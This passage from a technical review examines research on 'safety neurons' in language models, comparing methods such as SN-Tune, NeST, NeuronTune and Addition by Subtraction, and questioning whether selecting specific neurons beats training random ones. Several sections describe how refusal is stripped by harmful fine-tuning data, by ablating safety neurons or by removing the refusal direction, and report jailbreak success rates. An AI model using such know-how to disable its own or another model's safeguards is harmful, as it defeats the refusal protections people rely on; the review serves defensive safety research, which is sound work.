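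The starting scores match the two models' results on direct requests, so this test probably did not include jailbreaks. Even so, mathematics training reversed almost all of SN-Tune's gains. Mistral had refused every direct request after SN-Tune, but it complied with 72% of them after training on school mathematics problems. RSN-Tune preserved much more of its gains, with almost no loss in mathematics performance.

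The result fits the explanation about foundation neurons, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure which neurons the mathematics training changed. They also give no score for RSN-Tune before the mathematics training, so the table does not show how much safety each model lost. They attribute the remaining failures to a shortage of safety neurons that are not also foundation neurons. If that is right, it limits the approach, because avoiding more of the shared neurons leaves fewer to train.

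### Masks for other languages and for LoRA

A mask can also help transfer safety from one language to another. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang and colleagues found that refusal in other languages relies partly on neurons shared with English. They therefore unfroze only the English safety neurons and trained them on 802 English jailbreak prompts with safe responses, along with translations of both into languages such as Chinese, Bengali and Thai. Because the rest of the model is frozen, training can lower the loss on a Bengali prompt only by making the English safety neurons respond to it. The method updates less than 0.6% of the parameters, and they found that it made the model much safer in its weaker languages while preserving general ability.

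Combining a mask with LoRA takes an extra step, because the product of LoRA's two thin matrices, B and A, can normally change any neuron. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, worked with models that process images as well as text, and used the fact that each row of B affects only one neuron:

change in neuron i's incoming weights = (row i of B) × A

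They set the gradient to zero for every row of B that does not belong to a safety neuron. LoRA training normally starts with B at zero, so those rows stay at zero and the other neurons keep their original weights. The matrix A can train freely because it affects only the chosen neurons. With 8 columns in B, this updated less than 0.03% of the model's parameters.

### NeST: one update for a group of neurons

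NeST, a method from Behrouzi and colleagues, uses far more training data than SN-Tune but trains far fewer parameters. It trains for five epochs on about 20,000 examples. Half are harmful requests paired with refusals, and half are ordinary questions from Natural Reasoning paired with helpful answers. The harmful requests come from WildJailbreak, which contains both direct requests and jailbreak versions, but NeST uses only the direct ones. After selecting safety neurons with a probe, NeST trains them in groups, applying one shared update to neurons that respond to the same prompts.

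The grouping works as follows, separately for each weight matrix:

1. For every selected neuron, record its highest activation on each of the prompts used in the search. With N prompts, this gives N numbers, the neuron's activation profile.
2. Divide the profiles into k groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that keeps each profile as close as possible to the average of its group.
3. Repeat this for different values of k, and score how well separated the groups are.
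4. Keep the grouping with the best score. If none reaches a set minimum, put all the neurons in one group.

The score in the third step is the silhouette, which for a single neuron is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other neurons in its own group, and b is its average distance from the neurons in the nearest other group. If a is 2 and b is 8, the silhouette is (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75, which indicates a clear separation. A value near 0 means that the neuron lies on the border between two groups. The score for a grouping is the average over all its neurons.

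Training then learns one vector u for each group and adds it to the incoming weights w of every neuron in that group:

new wᵢ = wᵢ + u, where u is the vector for neuron i's group

Neurons in a group start with different weights and stay different, because they all move by the same amount in the same direction. The original weights stay frozen during training. Afterwards, the developer permanently adds the vectors to them, so the finished model has the same size and speed as before.

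NeST trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning because it trains only one vector for each group of selected neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, a matrix that turns a vector of 2,048 numbers into activations for 8,192 neurons has 2,048 × 8,192 weights, or about 16.8 million, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. If the selected neurons form two groups, NeST trains two vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or 4,096 in total. The model has 16 layers with two such matrices per layer, so two groups in every matrix would come to 131,072 trainable numbers, close to the 0.1 million that Behrouzi and colleagues report for this model. Across ten text-only models, NeST trained 0.4 million numbers on average, compared with 4.1 million for LoRA in its smallest form and 115.8 million for SN-Tune.

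Sharing an update makes sense only if the neurons in a group need similar changes. Behrouzi and colleagues checked this in Llama-3.2-1B by comparing the gradients of pairs of safety neurons during training. Gradients within a group pointed in similar directions, while those of neurons in different groups were often almost unrelated.

### More freedom makes NeST safer

NeST trains fewer parameters by selecting few neurons and making them share updates, but these choices don't make the model safer. On 1,000 held-out jailbreaks, NeST reduced the average attack success rate from 44.5% to 1.1% with its normal threshold, and a looser threshold, which admits more neurons, halved the remaining rate.

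Sharing updates between neurons followed the same pattern. The attack success rate averaged 1.5% when all the selected neurons in a layer shared a single update, and 0.3% when each neuron had its own, but separate updates raised the number of trainable parameters from 0.4 million to 5.3 million. Behrouzi and colleagues note that separate updates did slightly worse than shared ones in three models, and suggest that fully separate updates can cause overfitting. The differences in those models were at most 0.4 percentage points, or four prompts in a thousand, which is too small to support that explanation. The gap between the averages is mostly due to one model, Gemma-7B, where separate updates reduced the rate from 5.3% to 0.7%. Without Gemma-7B, the averages would be 0.6% for shared updates and 0.3% for separate ones.

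For a single model, 5.3 million numbers are still very few, and a developer who cares mainly about safety would have little reason to prefer shared updates. Shared updates are more attractive to someone who has to maintain many versions of a model.

### Reusing the neurons in later versions

Behrouzi and colleagues tested this use on ten models that other developers had fine-tuned from the original ten for special purposes, such as medicine, finance, programming or Japanese. The specialised versions were usually less safe, with an average attack success rate of 53.8%, compared with 44.5% for the originals. Phi-4-mini's rate rose from 25.7% to 58.0% after training on Chinese reasoning and science, although a Russian version of Llama-3.2-1B was somewhat safer than the original.

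Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its layout, so neuron 500 in layer 6 of the original still has a counterpart in the specialised version. NeST therefore reuses the original's list of safety neurons and their groups, and trains only new update vectors on the safety data. This brought the average down to 0.8%, with no model above 1.6%.

The repair avoids a new search for neurons but still requires training. Without a comparison that gives the same training to an equal number of random neurons, it is unclear whether the original list still identifies the right ones. The results for the specialised versions cover only attack success, so it is also unclear whether the medical model still answers medical questions as well as it did.

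### What NeST costs

NeST reduced general ability, with average accuracy falling from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU, from 74.0% to 69.1% on the ARC science questions and from 61.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K. The loss of almost five points on ARC is hard to dismiss for a method whose main attraction is that it leaves the rest of the model alone. Behrouzi and colleagues call these changes minor and note that some models, including Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B, lost nothing or even improved slightly. They give no corresponding figures for full fine-tuning or LoRA on the same data, so it is unclear whether NeST does less damage than ordinary training would.

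The evidence on over-refusal is weaker still. NeST models refused only 0.9% of 500 harmless questions, but these were ordinary reasoning questions from Natural Reasoning, the source of the harmless examples in the training data. The models had just been trained on thousands of similar questions, and probably few of the test questions looked dangerous, so the result is almost no evidence of how NeST affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

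Behrouzi and colleagues also argue that the benchmark scores are evidence against over-refusal, because a refusal on MMLU, ARC or GSM8K is marked wrong. The scores would rule out a model that refuses most questions, but not one that refuses harmless questions about poisons or weapons, since such questions are rare in science exams and school mathematics.

### Turning neurons up and down

Changing a neuron's incoming weights, as NeST does, can alter which patterns activate it. *NeuronTune* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes only how strongly the neuron acts. It learns a single scaling factor for each chosen neuron and multiplies the neuron's activation by it, which has the same effect as multiplying all the neuron's outgoing weights by that factor.

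The method selects two sets of neurons. Safety neurons contribute most to a safe answer when a harmful question comes with a jailbreak, and utility neurons contribute most to good answers to ordinary questions. The factors for safety neurons start above 1, and those for utility neurons start below 1. Training then adjusts both sets to reduce a weighted sum of two losses, one for safety and one for usefulness.

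In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks from 10.8% to 49.7%, while refusals of harmless instructions rose only from 2% to 3%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.4% to 60.9%. Without the learned factors, the model refused 93.7% of the jailbreaks, but the entropy of its text, a measure of variety, was only 1.7 bits, compared with 5.3 bits with them. Text with so little variety is usually repetitive and of little use.

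When Pan and colleagues kept 500 utility neurons and increased the safety neurons from 500 to 2,000, refusals of jailbreaks rose from 41.3% to 83.7%, but the model also refused more harmless requests. They suggest that some neurons serve both purposes, which agrees with the overlap between safety and helpfulness that Chen and colleagues found.

### Repairing a model without further training

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. If the data include harmful examples, whether by accident or on purpose, the model may stop refusing harmful requests. Earlier work by Wei and colleagues found that freezing the safety neurons during this training does not protect the model on its own. Several methods therefore repair the model afterwards by calculating new values for the safety neurons directly, without further gradient training.

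Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, copy the values from a safer model, which the provider prepares in advance. They start with two sets of LoRA weights, one from supervised fine-tuning and a safer one from preference optimisation, and continue in the direction that leads from the first to the second:

W_reference = W_preference + β (W_preference − W_supervised)

They set β to 0.9. If a weight is 0.10 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.20 after preference optimisation, its value in the reference model is 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.29. They then select the 20% of positions in the reference model's LoRA matrices that matter most for safe responses. They call these positions neurons, although each is a single matrix entry. When a customer's model is ready, they compare its values at these positions with the reference model's, layer by layer. The layers that differ most are the most likely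 to receive the reference values. Everywhere else, the model keeps what it learned from the customer's data.

Yi and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B after fine-tuning it to classify film reviews, with between 1% and 30% harmful instructions mixed into the data. The repair reduced the average share of harmful answers from 61.1% to 22.8%, and accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 95%. As a control, they also replaced randomly chosen positions in the model whose training data were 5% harmful. This reduced harmful answers from 56.6% to 46.1%, compared with 20.4% when they replaced the selected positions. They suggest that the random replacement helped because it happened to include some safety neurons. It could also be that copying almost any part of a safer model helps a little.

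The repair depends heavily on the original model's safety training. When that model had received supervised fine-tuning alone, the same procedure only reduced harmful answers from 53.3% to 46.6%.

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection*, do without a specially prepared reference model. Many developers publish a base model alongside a version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The difference between their weights, D = W_aligned − W_base, shows how that training changed the model. Han and colleagues use it to build a matrix

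P = D Dᵀ / dim(D)

where Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns exchanged, and dim(D) is a number that depends on the matrix's size. They select neurons that are important on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, and take more of them from layers about a third of the way through the model. For these neurons, they multiply the LoRA weights from the customer's training by P. This keeps the parts of the customer's update that lie along the directions in which safety training had changed the model, and removes the rest. They call the step a projection. Strictly speaking, a projection leaves unchanged anything that already lies in the right directions, whereas P also rescales it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from shrinking the customer's update.

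In a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on general instructions, this reduced the attack success rate from 55% to 14% and changed 5.38% of the parameters. It worked less well on a version fine-tuned on GSM8K, where the rate fell from 58% to 45%.

Both results come from keyword matching, which other tests by Han and colleagues show can be misleading. On questions about controversial politics, keyword matching gave the unrepaired model an attack success rate of 72%, but GPT-4o rated its answers 1.10 on average, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 10. Most of the answers were evidently harmless but lacked the wording of a refusal. On the GSM8K version, GPT-4o's average rating fell from 3.95 to 1.94, so the repair may have worked better there than the keyword figures suggest.

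A third method calculates a repair for languages in which a model is less safe than in English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* starts from the same harmful prompts in English and in another language. The aim is to make the safety neurons respond to the other language as they do to English. For each layer, let X contain the inputs that reach the safety neurons on harmful prompts in the other language, and let G be the gap between the activations these inputs produce and the English ones. H contains the inputs from harmless prompts. The method looks for the change ΔW in the safety neurons' weights that minimises

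‖X ΔW − G‖² + γ ‖H ΔW‖² + λ ‖ΔW‖²

The first term is small when the change closes the gap, the second when it has little effect on harmless prompts, and the third when the change itself is small. The numbers γ and λ set the balance between them. Because every term is a sum of squares, a formula gives the best answer in one step:

ΔW = (XᵀX + γ HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ XᵀG

where I is the identity matrix. A final step simplifies ΔW to a low-rank matrix, like the updates in LoRA, so that it does not fit accidental details of a few example prompts.

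Llama-3.2-1B gave unsafe answers to 149 of 313 harmful requests in Japanese before the edit and 81 after it. In Hebrew, the number rose from 109 to 115. Answers in Hebrew also became slightly less safe in the larger Llama-3.2-3B, but safer in all five Qwen models tested. Across languages, the edit lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3.2-1B from 28.3% to 17.5%, with almost no change in the model's ability to solve mathematics problems. The rate fell slightly further, to 14.9%, when the same calculation used safety neurons selected by a probe instead of the method's own.

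## Does it matter which neurons are trained?

Confining training to neurons that a search has linked to refusal usually makes a model safer. It is a separate question whether the search contributed anything. Studies of safety neurons often run together three claims:

1. Removing these neurons breaks refusal.
2. Training these neurons is enough to make a model safer.
3. Training these neurons works better than training an equal number of neurons elsewhere.

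Researchers can show that searching for specific neurons to train improves safety only by comparing the results with those from training other neurons. If training any 0.5% of a model's neurons worked equally well, a developer could pick them at random.

The ablation results do not show which neurons are best to train, because a neuron may be essential to the model's current refusals but no better than others for changing them. All neurons and attention heads add their output to the same residual stream, so training different ones can often produce a similar change. Training can also change what a neuron does without changing its weights, by altering the input it receives. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* cites an earlier finding that direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves the weights of many toxicity-related neurons largely unchanged and mainly suppresses their activity.

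### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

The doubt goes back to research on editing facts, in particular to Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They studied causal tracing, a method for finding the layers that carry a fact. In one example, a model completes a sentence about the location of the Space Needle with "Seattle", at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy sentence again, but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and see how much of the lost probability returns:

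tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.50, the tracing effect there would be 0.499 / 0.922, or about 0.54.

ROME, an editing method, changes one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a new answer. Its developers chose which layer to edit partly from average tracing effects. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing effects also show which layer to edit for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already got right, and edited each fact at several layers. If localisation were a good guide, edits should have worked best where the tracing effect was largest.

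Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. That makes the low correlation less surprising, but it does little to support localisation, because there is little reason to look for the right layer if an edit works at almost any of them.

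Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, using the same noisy input and the same correct answer as the target. On this task, tracing did predict editing success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

### The best edit at a random place

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied single attention heads rather than layers. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers). They tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

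The first experiment repeats an earlier method, inference-time intervention. This method trains a probe on each attention head's output to tell truthful answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The edit itself requires no training. For each selected head, the method subtracts the average output on false answers from the average on truthful ones, and adds a multiple of the difference to the head's output as the model generates text. Judge models rate the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The final score is the product of the two ratings, so a model gains little from evasive answers.

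As a control, Wang and Veitch made the same kind of edit at 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads worked far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would have concluded from this result alone that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch instead looked for the best possible edit at each location. They used a preference optimisation method similar to DPO, with the truthful answer as the better response and the false one as the worse. The edit takes the form

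new output = old output + (a · o) W b

where o is the combined output of all the heads in a layer and W is the matrix that writes it to the residual stream. Training learns two vectors. The vector b sets the direction of the edit, and a determines how strongly to apply it to the current text. To confine the edit to certain heads, they set b to zero for all the others.

With these trained edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as a model trained across all heads in all layers. The same random sets of heads that had performed poorly before often did just as well.

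Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and 5 matched the fully trained model. If the sample is typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work, though 24 draws are too few for a close estimate. The other 19 heads fell short, so location does matter when only one head is used. None of the five successful heads had an accurate probe, so probe accuracy was a poor guide to which heads would work.

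The first experiment was misleading because it used the same measurements to choose the heads and to calculate the edits. A probe works well at a head when truthful and false answers produce clearly different outputs there, and the difference between the average outputs for each then also gives a clean direction for the edit. At a head where the probe is inaccurate, that difference may be mostly noise, and adding noise does little for truthfulness. The random heads failed because the method calculated poor edits for them, whereas a well-trained edit at the same heads worked.

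Two details limit the result. The "full" training was rank-1 LoRA on the attention output matrices, so a model with all its weights trained might have done better. Also, Wang and Veitch restricted only b to the chosen heads. The vector a could still read the output of all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit at an uninformative head could use information from the other heads. The experiment therefore shows that edits at many heads can produce the change, but not that each of those heads contains the information the edit relies on.

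For fine-tuning, what matters is producing the intended change. Wang and Veitch found their best edits by training, so their experiment is in effect a test of targeted fine-tuning, though it used one model and targeted truthfulness instead of refusal.

### Safety neurons against random neurons

Shi and colleagues compared training safety neurons with training random ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, an image-and-text model. They scored each feed-forward neuron by its average activation multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. In each layer, they took the top 3% of neurons on harmful requests and discarded those that were also in the top 3% on harmless ones. They trained the remaining neurons with their masked version of LoRA. For the control, they trained the same share of neurons in each layer, chosen at random.

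The requests were in ten languages, with the harmful content mainly in the image or mainly in the text. The researchers used 9,830 examples for the search and the training, and a separate 5,080 for testing. They also removed both sets of neurons from the untrained model, which allows a direct comparison between ablation and training. These are the attack success rates:

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Harm mainly in the image | Harm mainly in the text |
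|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Random neurons removed | 26.1% | 20.7% |
| Safety neurons removed | 51.2% | 58.4% |
| Random neurons trained | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Safety neurons trained | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 7.2% | 6.9% |

The choice of neurons made a difference of 25 points for image risks and 38 for text risks when the researchers removed them, but only 1.5 and 1.9 points when they trained them. Training random neurons produced 94% of the improvement on image risks and 87% on text risks. Neurons can evidently be crucial to refusal but only slightly better to train than others.

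Shi and colleagues' results don't justify their conclusion that the neurons they selected are "irreplaceable" targets. Compared with training random neurons, the published rates correspond to about 37 fewer successful attacks out of 2,520 for image risks and 48 fewer out of 2,560 for text risks. They list a single random seed, and a different draw of random neurons or a second training run could change gaps of this size.

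The advantage may also have little to do with safety. The selection favours neurons with large outgoing weights, whose activations have a larger effect on the rest of the model when they change. Training them may therefore achieve more in the same number of steps. This would be a milder form of the problem that Wang and Veitch found, where the procedure suited the selected locations better than the random ones. A control matched for influence as well as layer would show how much of the advantage remains.

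### Random neurons in fact editing

*Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that the choice of neurons matters. It describes FiNE, a method for editing facts. To find the neurons that contribute most to the model's current answer, FiNE multiplies each neuron's activation by the amount its outgoing weights raise the score of the answer's tokens. It keeps the neurons with the largest products, about 20 per fact, and trains only their outgoing weights until the model gives the new answer.

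To test the search, they kept the rest of the procedure the same and replaced the selected neurons with random ones. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for selected neurons and the second for random neurons:

| Model | Gives the new answer | Gives it when the question uses another name for the subject | Keeps other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% / 85.6% | 90.6% / 60.8% | 84.2% / 85.0% |
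| LLaMA-2-7B | 99.9% / 98.9% | 89.8% / 73.9% | 92.6% / 89.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100% / 100% | 89.6% / 79.0% | 90.5% / 84.1% |

In the two LLaMA models, training random neurons worked about as well as training the selected ones when the test question was the one used in training. It worked much worse when the question referred to the same person or place by another name, so the choice of neurons mattered most for whether the edit carried over to new wordings.

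Part of this advantage may come from depth. FiNE's neurons are mostly in the higher layers, and Pan and colleagues do not say whether the random ones came from the same layers. When they restricted the search in LLaMA-2 to layer 5, the edited model gave the new answer 73.7% of the time when the subject was called by another name, no better than with random neurons. When they restricted it to layer 20, the figure was 87.3%. Choosing a suitable layer may therefore account for much of the search's benefit. Shi and colleagues' control removed the effect of layer choice by matching layers.

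When Pan and colleagues also tested ROME without its localisation step, its success rate fell by only 2 to 3 points in each model. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing contributes little. Localisation methods evidently differ in how useful they are.

If safety training behaves like fact editing, training random neurons could work well for familiar kinds of harmful request but worse than training selected neurons when the request is disguised. Shi and colleagues could not rule this out, because they tested the random neurons only on new requests from the same benchmark. They tested their selected neurons on other benchmarks and on jailbreaks such as GCG, but without the random control.

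### Neurons with close substitutes

If many neurons carry nearly the same information, a search will find some of them and miss others that would work equally well. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility for neurons that earlier research had linked to hallucination, meaning false answers that a model presents as fact. The study used two 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, one adapted for medicine.

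The model answered each question ten times. The researchers kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time, and trained a probe to tell the two groups apart from the activity of 348,160 feed-forward neurons. They trained the probe with an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The two to ten neurons with non-zero weights in each experiment counted as hallucination neurons.

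The probes worked reasonably well. On general trivia questions, for example, a probe using nine neurons scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the selected neurons were not special. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in the general model had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe left out. When two neurons carry similar information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the search on resampled data gave average overlaps of only 0.45 to 0.69, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

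The selected neurons had only a small effect on the model's answers. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on the trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while setting random neurons in the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%. The one-point gap between the two matters most here, but it is uncertain because the significance test only compared the ablated model with the unchanged one. The drop is also unexpected, since removing neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy. The probe may also keep neurons whose activity indicates a correct answer, which would explain the drop.

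Cavus and colleagues conclude that the search finds a real signal but not a unique set of neurons that produces it. They did not train the neurons, but if most of them have close substitutes, training the substitutes might work about as well. A random draw of nine neurons from 348,160 would almost certainly miss those substitutes, so a random control alone can make a set of neurons look more special than it is. Cavus and colleagues propose a stricter control that draws from neurons closely correlated with the selected ones, but have not yet run it.

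### What SN-Tune and NeST leave untested

The main evidence that training safety neurons works comes from SN-Tune and NeST, but neither has been shown to work better than training random neurons. Zhao and colleagues ablated random neurons but did not train them. Behrouzi and colleagues compared NeST with full fine-tuning, LoRA, circuit breaking and SN-Tune, none of which trains random neurons.

The closest thing to a control for NeST is LoRA, which Behrouzi and colleagues trained on the same data for equally long without selecting neurons. NeST's advantage over LoRA depends heavily on the judge. With Qwen3Guard, the average attack success rate was 7.6% for LoRA and 1.1% for NeST. With Llama Guard, the averages were 4.4% and 3.9%, and LoRA did better in four of the ten models, including Qwen2.5-7B, where the rates were 1.9% for LoRA and 8.1% for NeST. Full fine-tuning, which also doesn't select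 neurons, did best on average with both judges.

LoRA and NeST also restrict training in different ways, so even a consistent gap between them would not show that the choice of neurons caused it. A proper control would train the same number of randomly chosen neurons, in the same layers and matrices, on the same data. It would use several random draws and tune the learning rate separately for them, since a rate that suits the selected neurons may be too low for the random ones. With SN-Tune, ten such draws on an 8-billion-parameter model would need only about twenty minutes of training.

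The results support the claim that training these neurons can be enough to make a model safer, but without this control they don't show that the search helped. The refusals in the training data may account for most of the effect, as they did when Shi and colleagues trained random neurons. NeST also got better results with a looser selection threshold, which is what we would expect if the number of trained neurons matters more than their rank in the search.

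### Smaller updates and fewer side effects

Even if training random neurons makes a model just as safe, searching for specific ones could still be worthwhile. Training the right neurons might require a smaller update or do less damage to other abilities.

NeST trains few parameters, and with the original judge its attack success rate is within 0.1 percentage points of full fine-tuning's. But a random set of neurons of the same size would need just as little compute and storage. The search for neurons saves something only if random neurons need a larger update to reach the same level of safety, which NeST's experiments do not test. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, an edit at a single random head was sometimes enough.

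The evidence on side effects is better, although much of the benefit seems to come from changing few neurons, whichever they are. In LLaMA-2, other facts about the subject survived 49.1% of the time after a ROME edit, 89.4% after a FiNE edit to random neurons, and 92.6% after a FiNE edit to selected ones. In LLaMA-3, the figures were 41.9%, 84.1% and 90.5%. Selecting the neurons added only 3 to 6 points over choosing them at random. ROME changes an entire matrix, about 45 million weights in LLaMA-2, while FiNE changes about 97,000, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

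Results on a second measure of side effects are less consistent. Some questions have several correct answers, and an edit that adds a new one should leave the others in place. Edits with random neurons preserved the other answers better than edits with selected neurons in GPT-J and LLaMA-2, but worse in LLaMA-3. The GPT-J result is hard to interpret because edits with random neurons failed more often in that model, and a failed edit leaves the other answers unchanged.

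For safety training, the best evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who compared training only the safety neurons with ordinary LoRA. In LLaVA-OneVision, LoRA lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of image understanding, from 47.1 to 30.0, and the score on multilingual mathematics problems from 59.5 to 48.0. Training only the safety neurons instead raised the scores to 51.0 and 63.1. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, LoRA lowered the MM-Vet score from 55.2 to 46.8, while training only the safety neurons lowered it to 54.0. In both models, attacks also succeeded less often after training only the safety neurons than after LoRA.

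These results favour restricted training over ordinary LoRA, which updated almost four times as many parameters. They do not show that the neurons have to be chosen by a search. Shi and colleagues trained randomly chosen neurons in only one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and give no scores for general ability after that training. Qwen was also the only one of the three models in which ordinary LoRA did no damage on either test, so a difference between random and selected neurons would have been hard to detect there. Training random neurons in LLaVA-OneVision, where LoRA did the most harm, would be a much better test.

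## Can training make refusal depend on more neurons?

If refusal depends on a few neurons, anyone who can edit a model's weights can remove it. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

SN-Tune, Zhao and colleagues' method, trains the safety neurons already responsible for refusal to strengthen them, but the model still depends on the same small set afterwards. In 2026 several groups tried to spread refusal over more neurons by switching off the known safety neurons during training, so that the model had to learn to refuse without them, and switching them back on at the end.

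### Addition by Subtraction

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, rank feed-forward neurons by how differently they respond to a harmful prompt and a harmless one with nearly the same wording. Matching the wording avoids a weakness of NeST's search, in which the harmless prompts also differed in subject and style. They select about 5% of the neurons and then train the model as follows:

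1. Freeze the weights of all the selected neurons and switch off the highest-ranked fifth.
2. Train the rest of the model with DPO.
3. Switch off the next fifth after every 200 steps, so that all the selected neurons are off from step 800.
4. Switch all of them back on when training ends.

Because their weights were frozen, the original safety neurons are unchanged when they are restored, and the rest of the model keeps what it has learned. The most influential neurons are disabled first because, if training began with the minor ones, the model would keep refusing with the others and would have little to learn.

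The training data contain 1,000 preference pairs about harmful requests. To keep the model helpful on harmless requests, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko add 850 general instructions and 150 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program.

They tested the design on Gemma-2-2B by training it in several ways. They then repeated the neuron search on each trained version and removed what it found. A judge model scored the answers to 313 harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 1 (specific, convincing help):

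| Neurons switched off during training | Harm score after the attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 0.71 | 2% |
| None (DPO only) | 0.52 | 7% |
| Random neurons, gradually | 0.50 | 6% |
| All safety neurons from the start | 0.38 | 3% |
| All safety neurons at first, then gradually restored | 0.31 | 3% |
| Safety neurons, gradually | 0.23 | 4% |

Switching off random neurons added almost no benefit to ordinary preference training. This is compatible with the finding by Shi and colleagues that *training* random neurons works nearly as well as training safety neurons. A model that loses random neurons can still refuse, so the training doesn't push it to develop another way to refuse. The comparison somewhat favours the safety neurons, because the attack used the same search as the training.

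Switching off all the safety neurons at once left a score of 0.38, compared with 0.23 for the gradual method. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explain that switching them all off removes most of the model's refusal and also harms its other abilities, so training has to repair a damaged model with few examples. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the version that started with every safety neuron off and gradually restored them began from the same damaged model, yet reached 0.31. Changing the set of available neurons during training may itself help.

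The effect of the order of removal is also less certain than the benefit of removing safety neurons. The difference of 0.08 between two schedules on one small model is weak evidence, because training for four epochs instead of two worsened the gradual method's score by a similar amount, from 0.23 to 0.32.

### Results on four models

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko applied the full method to models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. They tested three kinds of tampering: removing neurons found by the search used in training, removing neurons found by a probe, and removing the refusal direction from the model's activations. They also tested jailbreak prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 harmful requests rewritten in various styles. They used ten of these styles, including slang, role-play and false claims of a benign purpose. The first three result columns give harm scores, and the last gives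 the average share of rewritten requests that the model fulfilled.

| Model | Neurons from the same search | Neurons from a probe | Refusal direction | Ten jailbreak styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
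| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 90% applies to the probe and refusal-direction attacks on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The average reduction against jailbreak prompts was between 38% and 68%. Persuasion still worked on some models. After training, Qwen-3-4B fulfilled 7% of the role-play requests, down from 52%, but it still fulfilled 58% of those that cited an expert's endorsement, down from 94%.

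Even so, the training data contained no jailbreaks. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) offers a possible reason for any improvement against them. Coalson and Hong found that prompts from six jailbreak methods all weakened the model's activity along its refusal direction, by up to 83%. If jailbreaks work partly by suppressing the same mechanism that a weight edit removes, a second mechanism should help against both.

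The preference training may also account for much of the resistance to jailbreaks. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test the DPO-only version on jailbreak prompts, so they cannot separate its effect from the effect of switching neurons off. Their comparison with circuit breaking shows that a model can resist disguised requests without spreading refusal across more neurons. On Llama-3-8B, circuit breaking did slightly better than Addition by Subtraction against the ten styles, at 16.1%. But removing the neurons found by a probe still raised the circuit-breaking model's harm score to 0.79, close to the untrained model's 0.84.

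The same doubt applies to truthfulness. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe a rise of 9 to 14 points on TruthfulQA in the four models as greater honesty. But *No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains from ordinary safety preference training, which switches nothing off. One TruthfulQA score rose by 10 points in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 11 points in an 8-billion-parameter one, so the gain probably comes from the preference data.

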